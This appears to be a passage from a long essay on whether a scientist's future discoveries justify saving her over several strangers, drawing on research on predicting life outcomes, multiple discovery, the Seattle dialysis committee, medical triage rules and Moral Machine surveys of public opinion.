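The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers can predict what will happen to particular people. Teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, including a child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. The organisers scored the entries against outcomes they had kept hidden for some families. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams took part. Some built their models on theory and earlier research,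 while others started with a large number of variables.

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues reported the results in 2020. Even the best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with a few variables. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth of the variation in the other four outcomes.

The probability of a rare outcome is also hard to estimate. Only 6 percent of the families in the data given to the teams had been evicted, so a forecaster who predicted no evictions would have been right about 94 percent of the time without knowing anything about the families. Similarly, someone who predicts that every scientist will fail to cure a major disease will almost always be right. But the break-even sum requires a reliable probability for an event that hardly ever happens, which is much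 harder to get than a high rate of correct predictions.

Checking a probability this small takes a long record. If 1,000 past scientists had prospects that looked just like hers, and each had a 0.1 percent chance of success, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of them succeeded. If each had a 0.01 percent chance, that figure would be 90 percent. A record of 1,000 failures is therefore compatible with both estimates, although they lead to opposite choices about whom to save.

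Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a study that had followed them for decades to learn why predictions go wrong. They think the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly. Interviews can uncover events that a dataset misses, but interviews with 40 families cannot show how much each kind of event matters. A family's risk of eviction is also not much like a scientist's chance of making a discovery. A scientist's public record of work ought to make her easier to predict.

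Research on scientific careers only partly supports the idea that future contributions can be estimated. In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues analysed the publications of 2,887 physicists and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern, called the random-impact rule, in a wider range of creative work. By this rule, a scientist who has written 40 papers and will write 20 more has a 1 in 3 chance that her most cited paper is still to come. The rule only compares her papers with each other, so it can't be used to predict whether any of them will save lives.

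Sinatra and colleagues also proposed a model in which a paper's impact is the product of two factors. One, called Q, is specific to the scientist and stays the same throughout her career. The other is luck, which varies randomly from paper to paper. A single success might be luck, but a long run of well-cited papers is enough to establish a high Q. This makes a career's total impact fairly predictable and the impact of the next paper much less so. The scientist on the track may well have a high Q, but the decider needs to estimate the impact of a single project.

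Two other papers question whether a stable Q is the right explanation. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) allows a person's usual level of performance to rise for a period. If that is correct, a scientist who has recently done unusually good work has better prospects than her whole record suggests, at least until the streak ends. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) attributes much more to chance. In an earlier model, scientists cite several papers chosen at random and copy some of their references, so already cited papers tend to gain more citations. That model did not fit Sinatra's findings, but the 2021 paper argues that a revised version could produce the same pattern without any differences in talent.

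Forecasting citations doesn't require knowing which explanation is right, but patients have a reason to care. If a paper became famous because people copied one another's references, it is weak evidence that its author can cure a disease.

Newer AI systems can make better use of some evidence. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, published in 2025, used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. The predictions were close to or better than those based on genetic data or expert assessment, and they held up among the 1,618 people with complete information, though with more variation. This is an advance in predicting people's lives from text, but the study covers one cohort, whose schooling may have little in common with that of children today. Many people also reach any given level of education, so a system that can predict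 who will get a degree may still be unable to predict which of several thousand medical researchers will find a cure.

### Who would have found it anyway

Even a perfect forecast of the scientist's success would leave open how much later others would make the same discoveries without her. Several people have sometimes made the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such discoveries in 1922. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". He pointed out that much of what Henry Cavendish found remained unknown after his death, and that others later rediscovered it.

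If every discovery is a multiple, nobody is irreplaceable and D is always finite, though it might still be long. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that a discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. With fewer people working on it, a nearly certain discovery could therefore become a matter of chance. Merton also thought that when a scientific genius is missing, a large group of lesser scientists eventually makes the same discoveries. Replacing her would then take many people, and presumably more time.

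Lists of famous coincidences cannot show how common they are. The economist Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews attempts to count them:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 percent per project, if the average project was half finished.
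- In structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9 percent of proteins.
- Among American patents, disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02 percent of successful applications.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a constant 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the probability that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent, so most dropped ideas would not soon be published by someone else.

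But most ideas are not cures for major diseases. In structural biology, the proteins that looked most important in advance attracted far more teams, and the most popular group received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. As an illustration, Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, which would leave a 12 percent chance of a 20-year wait. He thinks the hardest discoveries to replace are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

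In the break-even sum, a disease that kills many people raises R, but it also attracts more researchers, which lowers D. A decider who takes R from a deadly disease and D from an obscure research topic will overestimate what the scientist is worth. A scientist whom nobody could replace may be working on something whose value the decider would not recognise.

Even if someone else would eventually make her discovery, a short delay to something very valuable can outweigh several lives. The memoir *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022* offers one scientist's opinion that if Watson and Crick had not discovered the double helix, other investigators would have done so within a year or two. If the same were true of the cure, a year's delay would lead to 100,000 deaths in the earlier example, and the break-even value of p would fall to 0.004 percent.

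*Lost voices*, by the neuroscientist Marder (2015), compares the early death of a scientist to the deaths of Janis Joplin and John Lennon, whose unwritten songs nobody else could write. Clancy's account of Cold War mathematics gives this some support. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Individuals and the schools they found can shape what a country knows. But patients do not need a cure to come from a particular scientist, so Marder's comparison fits a scientist's style and choice of questions better than it fits a treatment that several laboratories are racing to finish.

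### What happens after a star scientist dies

The most direct evidence comes from scientists who died early. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined what happened to the fields of eminent life scientists after their deaths. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, but other researchers published more. In the 2015 working paper, which covered 452 scientists, they estimated the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 percent.

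The newcomers' articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and they drew on different earlier research. Many of the newcomers had not worked in the field before. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive, and that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

This finding undermines the assumption that losing an eminent scientist must set her field back. If new people bring better ideas, some discoveries may come sooner without her, and D would be negative for those discoveries. A decider who counted only the projects that would end with her death would overlook the projects that her presence prevents.

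The cure in the example might still not arrive on time. Azoulay and colleagues measured articles and citations, not patients saved, and a field can flourish while one nearly finished project stalls. Her collaborators are probably the people best able to finish her project, and in the study, collaborators' output in the field fell. Newcomers might eventually find a better treatment by another route, but too late for patients who need help within the next few months. The study also concerns scientists who already dominated their fields, so it is a poor guide to what happens when an unknown young researcher dies. The evidence is a good reason to lower p × D for an eminent scientist whose discovery is still years away. It is a much weaker reason if she has finished the trials and only she knows how to make the drug.

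### The strangers nobody describes

Even a perfect estimate of the scientist's contribution would be only half of the comparison. The break-even formula assumes that everyone's other contributions come to the same total on both sides, but there are five strangers and only one scientist. Suppose that an average person, the scientist included, can expect to save c other lives, apart from any cure. Each survivor then counts for 1 + c, and the condition becomes

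p × D × R > (n − 1) × (1 + c)

If c is 0.5, her work has to be worth six lives instead of four, and the break-even value of p rises from about 0.05 to 0.07 percent. If c is above about 1.1, saving the strangers saves more lives in expectation, even with an expected gain of 8.3 lives from her work. Most people probably save fewer than 1.1 lives, but the lack of a description of the strangers doesn't justify setting c at zero.

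A decider who knows nothing about a stranger should use the average future contribution of the people who might plausibly be standing there. The philosopher Greaves gives a simpler example of reasoning from ignorance. Someone who knows only that a coin is about to land heads or tails should be 50 percent confident of heads, rather than giving heads a probability of zero.

Uncertainty about what someone will contribute doesn't make every probability 50 percent. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines someone about to draw a book from a shelf where each cover has a single colour. Treating "red" and "not red" as equally likely gives red a probability of one half, but treating every colour as equally likely gives red a much lower probability. Similarly, a stranger either will or will not cure a disease, but that is no reason to put his chances at one half. Figures on how many people do medical research,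 and how often they succeed, are a much better starting point.

The source of the description also matters. If a hospital records every patient's occupation, the decider learns something about a patient from the entry "retired". But the decider learns nothing about the strangers from the fact that a newspaper profiled the scientist and never mentioned them. The decider should also give the profile itself less weight, because newspapers choose researchers who sound as if they are about to succeed, and some of those researchers will turn out to have been further away than they thought.

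More information about the strangers could change the choice in either direction. One of them might be the scientist's rival, working on the same cure. If the scientist died, the rival could still find it, perhaps with almost no delay. The decider cannot assume this, but five unknown people are more likely than one to include a rival, a nurse or a parent. Before anyone describes the scientist's work, the five therefore also have higher expected contributions than she does.

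### Effects that nobody can trace

The formula includes the patients a cure would save but leaves out everything that happens because they lived. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have almost no idea what the total consequences of their actions will be, and that this is a serious objection to consequentialism. Greaves replied by distinguishing ordinary unpredictability from a more troubling kind.

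To illustrate the ordinary kind, Greaves imagines pausing to help an old lady across a road. This slightly delays other people, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which children are born. Those children then do things that other children would not have done. Such effects do not fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go forwards or backwards. The walker's expected distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. As a result, nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping the old lady will turn out better over all of history.

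Greaves thinks that people can still make sensible decisions in such cases. Helping the old lady could lead to a dictator in the next century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would, so these possibilities don't affect which action has the higher expected value. A rescuer choosing between the scientist and the strangers can also ignore freak consequences of this kind.

The more troubling cases, which she calls *complex cluelessness*, have serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Charity evaluators recommend insecticide-treated bednets because the nets prevent children from dying of malaria. But each child who survives also adds to the population for perhaps 60 years and may have children, while lower child mortality affects how many children other families have. These effects could be larger than the benefit to the child, and people disagree about whether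 a bigger population would be good or bad. Unlike the stories about the dictator, the arguments on the two sides don't mirror each other, so there is no reason to give them equal weight.

A cure that saves 100,000 people a year raises the same problem on a larger scale. Beckstead argued that long-run ripple effects are a reason to value some rescues more than others, but if Greaves is right, it may be unclear whether those effects are good at all. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would leave even the old lady's case unresolved.

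Uncertainty about distant effects does not favour saving the five strangers over the scientist, because saving five people instead of one also affects the population, and the distant effects of that change and of everything the five go on to do are unknown too. If distant effects are ignored, they must be ignored on both sides. The patients a cure saves in its first years would still count, because those effects are not distant.

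The main reply to complex cluelessness is that a rational person always has some definite degree of confidence in each possibility, even when the evidence is poor. On this view, a person deciding between two actions should settle on those probabilities as best they can and choose the action with the higher expected value. Greaves accepts that this may be correct, but she also explores the alternative that weak evidence should leave a person with a set of probability estimates and no reason to prefer any one of them.

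Suppose that, in the break-even example, the evidence cannot rule out any value of p between 0.01 and 0.1 percent. The lower values favour saving the strangers, and the higher ones favour saving the scientist. Under the most permissive rule that Greaves considers, an action is wrong only if some alternative is better on every estimate, so the decider may save either side. Under the strictest rule she considers, an action is wrong if an alternative is better on even one estimate, which rules out both rescues and leaves the decider without guidance.

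Choosing a single value of p avoids this, but two people with the same evidence could reasonably choose different values and save different people. That may be tolerable among bystanders, but an official who writes a hospital's rules has to defend his value to patients who would live under a different one.

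## What happened when hospitals weighed a patient's value to others

Hospitals have had to write such rules with estimates no better than these. In the early 1960s, a committee of volunteers in Seattle decided which people with kidney failure would get dialysis, which could keep them alive. The committee openly considered each patient's value to others.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

A dialysis machine cleans the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed. Until 1960, connecting a patient to one destroyed an artery and a vein each time, so doctors used it only for people whose kidneys were likely to recover after a few treatments. Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, solved the problem with a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) describes the first patient, Clyde Shields, a 39-year-old machinist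 who was dying when he received the tube in March 1960. He lived another eleven years.

The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened at Swedish Hospital in January 1962. According to du Toit and Millum, it had room for only 17 patients at first, when about 10,000 Americans a year were dying of kidney failure. The centre's own account, Northwest Kidney Centers' *Dr. Christopher Blagg writes about the start of dialysis in Seattle*, gives the number of places as nine. University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis* gives it as up to 12, for 60 patients in need.

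The centre chose its patients in two stages. First, a board of doctors removed anyone it considered medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. Alexander (1962), a journalist writing in *Life* magazine, reported that the doctors also advised rejecting all children and everyone over 45. They advised against older patients because these tended to develop other serious illnesses. They feared that the treatment would terrify children, and they thought it would be a mistake to accept children and then have to turn away parents whose children depended on them.

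Seven unpaid volunteers made the final choice: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They kept their names secret and knew the candidates only by number. The doctors gave them no guidelines. At their first meeting they discussed drawing straws, and the surgeon told Alexander he had almost been ready to vote for it. Instead they listed factors to consider, including age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential.

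They also limited the programme to residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. Du Toit and Millum say the committee ruled out people who couldn't afford the treatment, which cost $15,000 a year. By 1965, Sanford reports, the centre expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years, and one small town held pancake breakfasts and bake sales to raise the money for a young milkman. Among the remaining candidates, the committee favoured parents, the educated, people with jobs and those able to help others.

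Alexander pieced together one of the meetings from the members' memories. The committee had two places to fill and five candidates: a chemist, an accountant, an aircraft worker with six children, a small businessman with three, and a woman from Walla Walla whose family had no money to move to Seattle. The housewife on the committee said that if they were looking for the highest potential of service to society, the chemist and the accountant had the best education. In Sanford's summary, the banker replied that this might not be enough, because both men had provided for their families and their deaths would not burden society. The committee chose the aircraft worker and the businessman.

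The members judged a patient's value to others both by what he would contribute if he lived and by the burden his death would leave behind, and these two measures favoured different candidates. Alexander concluded that a candidate could improve his chances by fathering many children, throwing away all his money and falling ill when he had little competition. The lawyer believed in principle that a man's contribution to society should decide the matter, but even he doubted that he would give a great painting or symphony more weight than the needs of a woman with six children.

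This does not mean the committee considered research a poor reason to save someone, because in Alexander's reconstruction nobody asked what the chemist was working on. The members had only a case history from each candidate's own doctor, and some doctors wrote better than others. The state official admitted that they had been making life-or-death decisions "on a virtually intuitive basis". They had just agreed to hire a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist to collect better information.

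### The critics, and how the selection ended

Alexander's article made the committee famous, and an NBC television documentary followed in 1965. The most influential criticism came two years later in a law review article by David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier. As Sanford recounts, they accused the committee of measuring people by a "middle-class suburban value system" and wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They accepted that the committee might have needed wide discretion while dialysis was experimental, but thought justice required an open and fair method of choosing once it was an established treatment. They weren't sure which method was best, but thought any of those they considered was better than comparing candidates' social worth.

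Du Toit and Millum distinguish two objections made at the time. Some critics thought that considering a patient's capacity to contribute was an affront to equality. Others accepted the idea in principle but expected it to do more harm than good. The Seattle case better supports the second objection, because it shows how easily a well-meaning committee could mistake respectability for usefulness. The first objection would stand even if the committee had judged everyone's contributions perfectly.

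Nobody can check how well the committee judged what patients would contribute, because the patients it rejected died and can't be compared with those it chose. *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America* (Ross, 2012) argues that dialysis largely failed to return patients to productive lives, citing a 71 percent unemployment rate among American dialysis patients aged 18 to 64. But that figure comes from a much later and larger group of patients. The Seattle doctors accepted only adults up to 45 with no other serious disease, and the businessman was working seven hours a day within a year of starting treatment.

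The centre stopped choosing between patients because it no longer needed to. University of Washington Magazine dates the end of the committee to 1967, when home dialysis had freed more beds, while Sanford dates it to 1971, when there was enough money to treat every suitable patient whom doctors referred. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most people with permanent kidney failure. This removed the need to choose between dialysis patients, but did not settle how to choose fairly. The kidney programme grew from about 16,000 patients in 1974 to 135,000 in 1988, and its yearly cost rose from $229 million to $3 billion.

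Committees still choose which patients receive dialysis where it is scarce. CBHD's *When Will We Ever Learn*, a commentary from a Christian bioethics centre, describes a South African committee that assessed 2,442 patients and rejected nearly 53 percent. It accuses the committee of reviving Seattle's criteria. That comparison is only partly fair to the guidelines the Western Cape later adopted, which are described in *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness*. The guidelines sort patients into three priority groups by medical and social factors, but their main aim is to find those who will do best after a kidney transplant, since the province cannot afford to keep people on dialysis indefinitely. Patients can find out how the committee decides and appeal its decisions.

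Still, a patient's medical prospects are hard to separate from his social position. One of the first doctors to offer long-term dialysis in London thought it best suited people with a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income, according to *Harveian Oration 2025*. Each of these might help a patient keep up a demanding treatment. A hospital that considered only the benefit to the patient could therefore favour many of the same people as the Seattle committee did.

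### How American hospitals allocate organs

The American rules for donated organs leave out most of what the Seattle committee considered. Du Toit and Millum describe the rules as they stood in 2014. When an organ became available, a database listed the compatible patients. The choice between them depended on how urgently each patient needed a transplant, how well the patient was likely to do with one, how long the patient had waited and how far away the organ was. A surgeon got no priority for the patients she might later save. Britain, Australia and New Zealand had similar policies.

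The lung rules that took effect in March 2023 replaced a sequence of categories with a single score that combines medical urgency, expected survival, the difficulty of finding a compatible organ and the practicalities of getting it to the patient. Children and people who donated an organ while alive receive extra points. The points for donors give them credit for help they have already given to others, which a hospital can confirm from its records, whereas it would have to guess whether a scientist will make a discovery.

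These rules apply only to patients who have reached the waiting list, and only about a third of Americans with kidney failure are even referred for a transplant assessment. In *Exploring Early Barriers to Kidney Transplant*, McDonnell, Idler and Wilk (2024) interviewed 39 professionals who care for dialysis patients, including doctors, nurses and social workers. Most said they referred every patient for assessment, but in practice they gave more of their limited time, teaching and encouragement to the patients they considered "ideal".

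Hospital committees decide whom to put on the transplant waiting list, and *Guiding ethical principles in transplant candidate selection committees* reports that their practices vary between centres. It also cites liver transplant studies that found bias against Black patients, whom reviewers rated differently on psychological and social grounds. These findings show that a strict rule at the end of the process leaves room for personal judgments earlier on, as a ban on considering contributions probably would too. They don't show that staff rank patients by what they will contribute.

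### Priority for people who save others in the same emergency

Pandemic planners have tried to separate overall social worth from a narrower kind of usefulness. If nurses fall ill during an epidemic, their patients may die for lack of care, so a vaccine that keeps one nurse at work can protect several other people. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel call this usefulness *instrumental value*. Their proposed system for allocating scarce treatment gives priority to younger people, considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses lotteries. It considers instrumental value only in public health emergencies.

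That year, an ethics subcommittee of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discussed the same distinction in draft guidance on ventilators. Planners feared that a pandemic like that of 1918 would require twice as many ventilators as the country had. According to Sanford, the subcommittee cited the Seattle controversy as a reason not to judge anyone's overall worth to society. It did not rule out giving priority to health workers, but it called the idea highly controversial and required "good evidence that the measure is necessary and will be effective".

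That evidence is easier to find for vaccines than for ventilators. A vaccinated nurse may keep working throughout an epidemic, but a nurse who needs a ventilator is already seriously ill and may take weeks or months to recover. Suppose she and a clerk would be equally likely to survive if given the last ventilator. If she has a 5 percent chance of returning to work before the epidemic ends, and would then save two patients whom nobody else could save, choosing her saves an average of 0.1 extra lives, which is a weak reason to deny the clerk any chance of living.

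New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines gave health workers no priority, partly for this reason. The state's advisers also worried that in some places health workers might take most of the ventilators and leave few for anyone else.

In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020), by contrast, Emanuel and colleagues recommended that tests, protective equipment, intensive-care beds, ventilators, treatments and vaccines go first to front-line health workers and people who keep essential services running, especially those who are hard to replace. They accepted that a worker on a ventilator might not recover in time to return to work and help. But they thought priority would also recognise the risks these workers had taken for others and might discourage them from staying at home. The first of these two reasons is based on past service, so it would apply even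 to a nurse who would never work again. Neither reason would support giving priority to a scientist whose claim depends entirely on what she may discover.

When Covid-19 vaccines arrived in December 2020, the committee that advises the CDC on vaccination recommended vaccinating about 21 million health workers and 3 million residents of long-term care facilities first. The British committee began with care-home residents and their carers, followed by people aged 80 and over and front-line health and social care workers. Both plans protected staff early, but they also gave early priority to some of the people most likely to die of the disease. Care-home residents were included because of their own risk, not because anyone expected them to save others.

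Both plans also had to define a health worker. The American definition included unpaid staff and people who might be exposed to infectious material without ever treating a patient. This makes sense if the aim is to keep a hospital open, since wards need cleaners as well as surgeons. But an employer who controls the definition can easily favour senior people. In the same month, Stanford's hospitals used a formula to allocate their first 5,000 doses, and it selected only seven of more than 1,300 resident doctors, many of whom were treating Covid-19 patients. The formula gave credit for age and place of work, but the residents were young and had no fixed department. Stanford apologised and revised the plan. Emanuel and colleagues had warned that wealthy, famous or powerful people might abuse such a priority to get ahead of medical staff, as some had already done with tests.

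A committee that judged each patient separately would also need time. The Seattle volunteers could meet to discuss their candidates, but doctors may have to allocate a ventilator within hours or minutes. *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* suggests that digital technology could now bring a committee together fast enough. Even then, its members would have to judge patients' usefulness with even less information than the Seattle committee, which had too little. A rule that gives priority to people in certain jobs is quicker to apply, because a hospital already knows who its nurses are.

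### A nurse's patients and a scientist's

All these hospital choices are rescue cases, so they don't establish whether anyone may turn a trolley onto a person who was safe. In 1962, Alexander raised the harder question of whether a patient already on a machine should have to give it up if he develops cancer and a healthier candidate is waiting. Emanuel and colleagues thought doctors could justifiably take a ventilator from one patient to give it to others in need if this would save more lives. Even then, the patient who loses the machine dies of his own disease, unlike the person hit by the trolley.

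The nurse and the scientist might both deserve priority because of the people they could save, but the case for the nurse depends mostly on her job. Nurses on a crowded ward treat patients every day, so a planner can estimate the effect of losing 50 of them without predicting what any one of them will do. Most medical researchers will not cure a fatal disease this year, so giving all of them priority would be a very inefficient way to protect the few who might. To favour this scientist, a hospital would have to predict how one person's project will turn out, a kind of prediction the Seattle committee never made reliably.

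A hospital that gives priority only for help in the same emergency also has a clear limit on which benefits to count. Brock worried that if health officials considered every indirect effect, they would soon rely on consequences too distant to estimate. Persad and du Toit reply that a convenient measure is no use if it leaves out what matters, just as polling one classroom is a poor way to learn what a whole country wants. They are right that the scientist's patients matter no less because they are hard to count. But a doctor with one ventilator cannot wait for better research on the scientist's prospects, so a hospital may have good reason to use the narrower rule even if it sometimes leads to the wrong choice.

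A researcher like the one on the quarantined ward, who could finish a treatment in time to save the other patients, might well meet the CDC draft's requirement for evidence.

Emanuel and colleagues allowed a small priority for people who contribute to medical knowledge. They thought patients who had joined trials of Covid-19 vaccines or treatments should come before others with a similar prognosis, because the participants had taken a risk and because the priority might encourage more people to volunteer. However, they meant it only to break ties. Under the same limit, a scientist's work could decide between her and one other patient with equal prospects, but not between her and five strangers.

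## How people judge these choices and the machines that make them

Officials, doctors and committees wrote the hospital rules, and the public might have ranked the same patients differently. Psychologists study public opinion by describing imaginary emergencies and asking people who should live. One of the biggest such studies is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it cannot avoid killing someone.

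### How the Moral Machine worked

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw pictures of two outcomes side by side and clicked on the one they preferred. In one, a self-driving car stayed on course and killed a group of one to five characters, and in the other it swerved and killed a different group. The 20 types of character included children, elderly people, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

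Each session had 13 of these questions. The software generated one completely at random and the other 12 to test six features: species, age, gender, fitness, social status and the number of characters. It also varied which group the car would hit if it stayed on course, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

To measure the effect of a feature such as age, Awad and colleagues subtracted the rate at which visitors spared the elderly from the rate at which they spared the young. The difference was 0.49. In each question about age, visitors had to spare either a younger group or an older one, so the two rates add up to 1. That means visitors spared the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time and the older group about 25.5 percent. The software chose the other details at random, so they are unlikely to explain the gap.

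### Larger groups and higher status

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In Awad and colleagues' chart, the effect of numbers averages roughly 0.5, so visitors spared the larger group about three times in four. The effect of social status is roughly a third, so they spared executives over homeless people about two times in three. Whether the car had to swerve made little difference, with an effect of 0.06 in favour of staying on course. That fits Foot's account of the tram driver, who will kill somebody whatever he does.

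The effects of numbers and status come from separate tests, and neither measures how many strangers people would give up for one person they valued more. The two effects therefore don't show that people care more about numbers than about status, or that they would save five strangers instead of one scientist. When the software tested status, it put the same number of characters on each side. When it tested numbers, it put the same kinds of character on both sides and then added extra ones to one side, so that an executive and a boy might face an executive, a boy and two women. Only the random question could set one executive against five homeless people.

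Preferences also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin America and places with some French influence.

The preference for people of higher status was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. People in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. These comparisons describe only the people who chose to visit the website. Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers should not treat the results as conclusive evidence of what a society wants.

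### Executives, doctors and scientists

Social status is only a rough stand-in for future contribution. Visitors might have spared the executive because they admired success, assumed that the homeless person had fewer years to live, or disliked homeless people. Even those who considered contributions had to guess what the executive did and whether somebody else could do it.

Differences between countries also give reason to doubt that visitors were estimating what each person would do for others. In countries with more economic inequality, people treated executives and homeless people more unequally, and it is not obvious why such estimates would depend on the gap between rich and poor. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences.

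The doctors in the Moral Machine resemble the scientist more closely. Awad and colleagues compared how often visitors spared each character, when it appeared alone, with how often they spared an ordinary man or woman. The doctors ranked fifth and sixth of 18 characters, behind the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, but ahead of the athletes and the executives. Visitors spared the girl 15 percentage points more often than an ordinary adult, and the doctors by a smaller margin.

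Some of that advantage may come from concern for the doctors' future patients, but gratitude for past work or the prestige of the profession may also contribute. An experiment could separate these causes by comparing a doctor who is still working with one who retired yesterday, or a researcher close to a cure with one whose project has just failed.

### Whether people want a car to rank lives

The Moral Machine used forced-choice questions, which allow only the listed answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this format is bad at detecting a wish to treat people equally, because equal treatment is not one of the options.

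Their first study had 2,352 participants, who roughly matched the American and British populations. About half had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. For example, 87.7 percent chose to save women rather than men. The others could also choose to have the car treat the two groups equally, and 97.9 percent chose this option when the groups were men and women. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about numbers, where people still wanted the car to save the larger group.

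The word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which could have made equality more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This time 84.7 percent wanted the car to ignore status. In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people it would hit. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Nearly 90 percent chose the first car.

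In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues accepted that the method affects the answer, but defended their own method. They argued that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have chosen by some other feature, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero. They also pointed out that the new wording in the second study reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. A third option that had the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would presumably have reduced it further.

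The reply also included new data from sliders that visitors could use after a session to set how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The settings of 585,531 visitors still favoured saving more lives, the young and people who crossed legally. The same visitors had tended to spare executives in the dilemmas, but their most common setting for status was equal treatment. Awad and colleagues thought these people would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their choices.

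The two sides therefore agree about the number of lives and status, the features that matter most here. People want a car to save more lives even when they can ask it not to, and most do not want it to consider status. The two sides still disagree about age, where the answer seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

These findings do not show that people would object to a car that protected someone because of the lives she was about to save, since the questions about status did not mention any such lives. The third study also combined several personal features, so a participant who would have accepted giving surgeons priority might have rejected the second car because it discriminated by gender. Bigman and Gray asked how cars should be programmed, whereas the Moral Machine showed visitors one crash at a time. A person might spare a doctor in a particular crash and still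 not want a rule that puts doctors first.

### Throwing the switch in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode with traditional trolley cases, in which a man must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five workers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people to three of them. Two were Thomson's footbridge case and her bystander case, here called the switch case. In the third, the loop case, turning the trolley sends it towards one worker whose body will stop it before it reaches the five. The table gives the average across countries.

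| Case | Share who would sacrifice one person |
|---|---|
| Switch | 81 percent |
| Loop | 72 percent |
| Footbridge | 51 percent |

The order was the same in every country, so Awad and colleagues suggest that it comes from basic features of human thinking rather than local customs. Overall willingness to sacrifice someone varied much more, and was higher in the United States than in China or Japan.

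Support for the sacrifice was also higher in countries with more *relational mobility*, where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones. The correlation for the switch case was 0.67. Awad and colleagues think this may be because people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, and a bad impression does more harm where friends are hard to replace. The pattern came mostly from the Asian countries in the data, and it does not prove that mobility causes the difference.

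About a third of the participants were young, college-educated men. *Small-scale utilitarianism* provides a partial check from a horticultural population in Nicaragua, a group very different from the usual audience of an internet quiz. It found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several in trolley cases.

Thomson built her explanation on the judgment that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, but about half of this sample would push him. She can therefore no longer take that judgment for granted, though her explanation could still be right, and a more representative sample might agree with her more.

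The figures are also less informative about the switch case than they look. Respondents were asked what the man by the tracks "should" do, and could answer only that he should act or should not. Someone who thought, as Thomson did in 1985, that the man was permitted but not required to throw the switch could not express that view.

### Saving a person and not killing one

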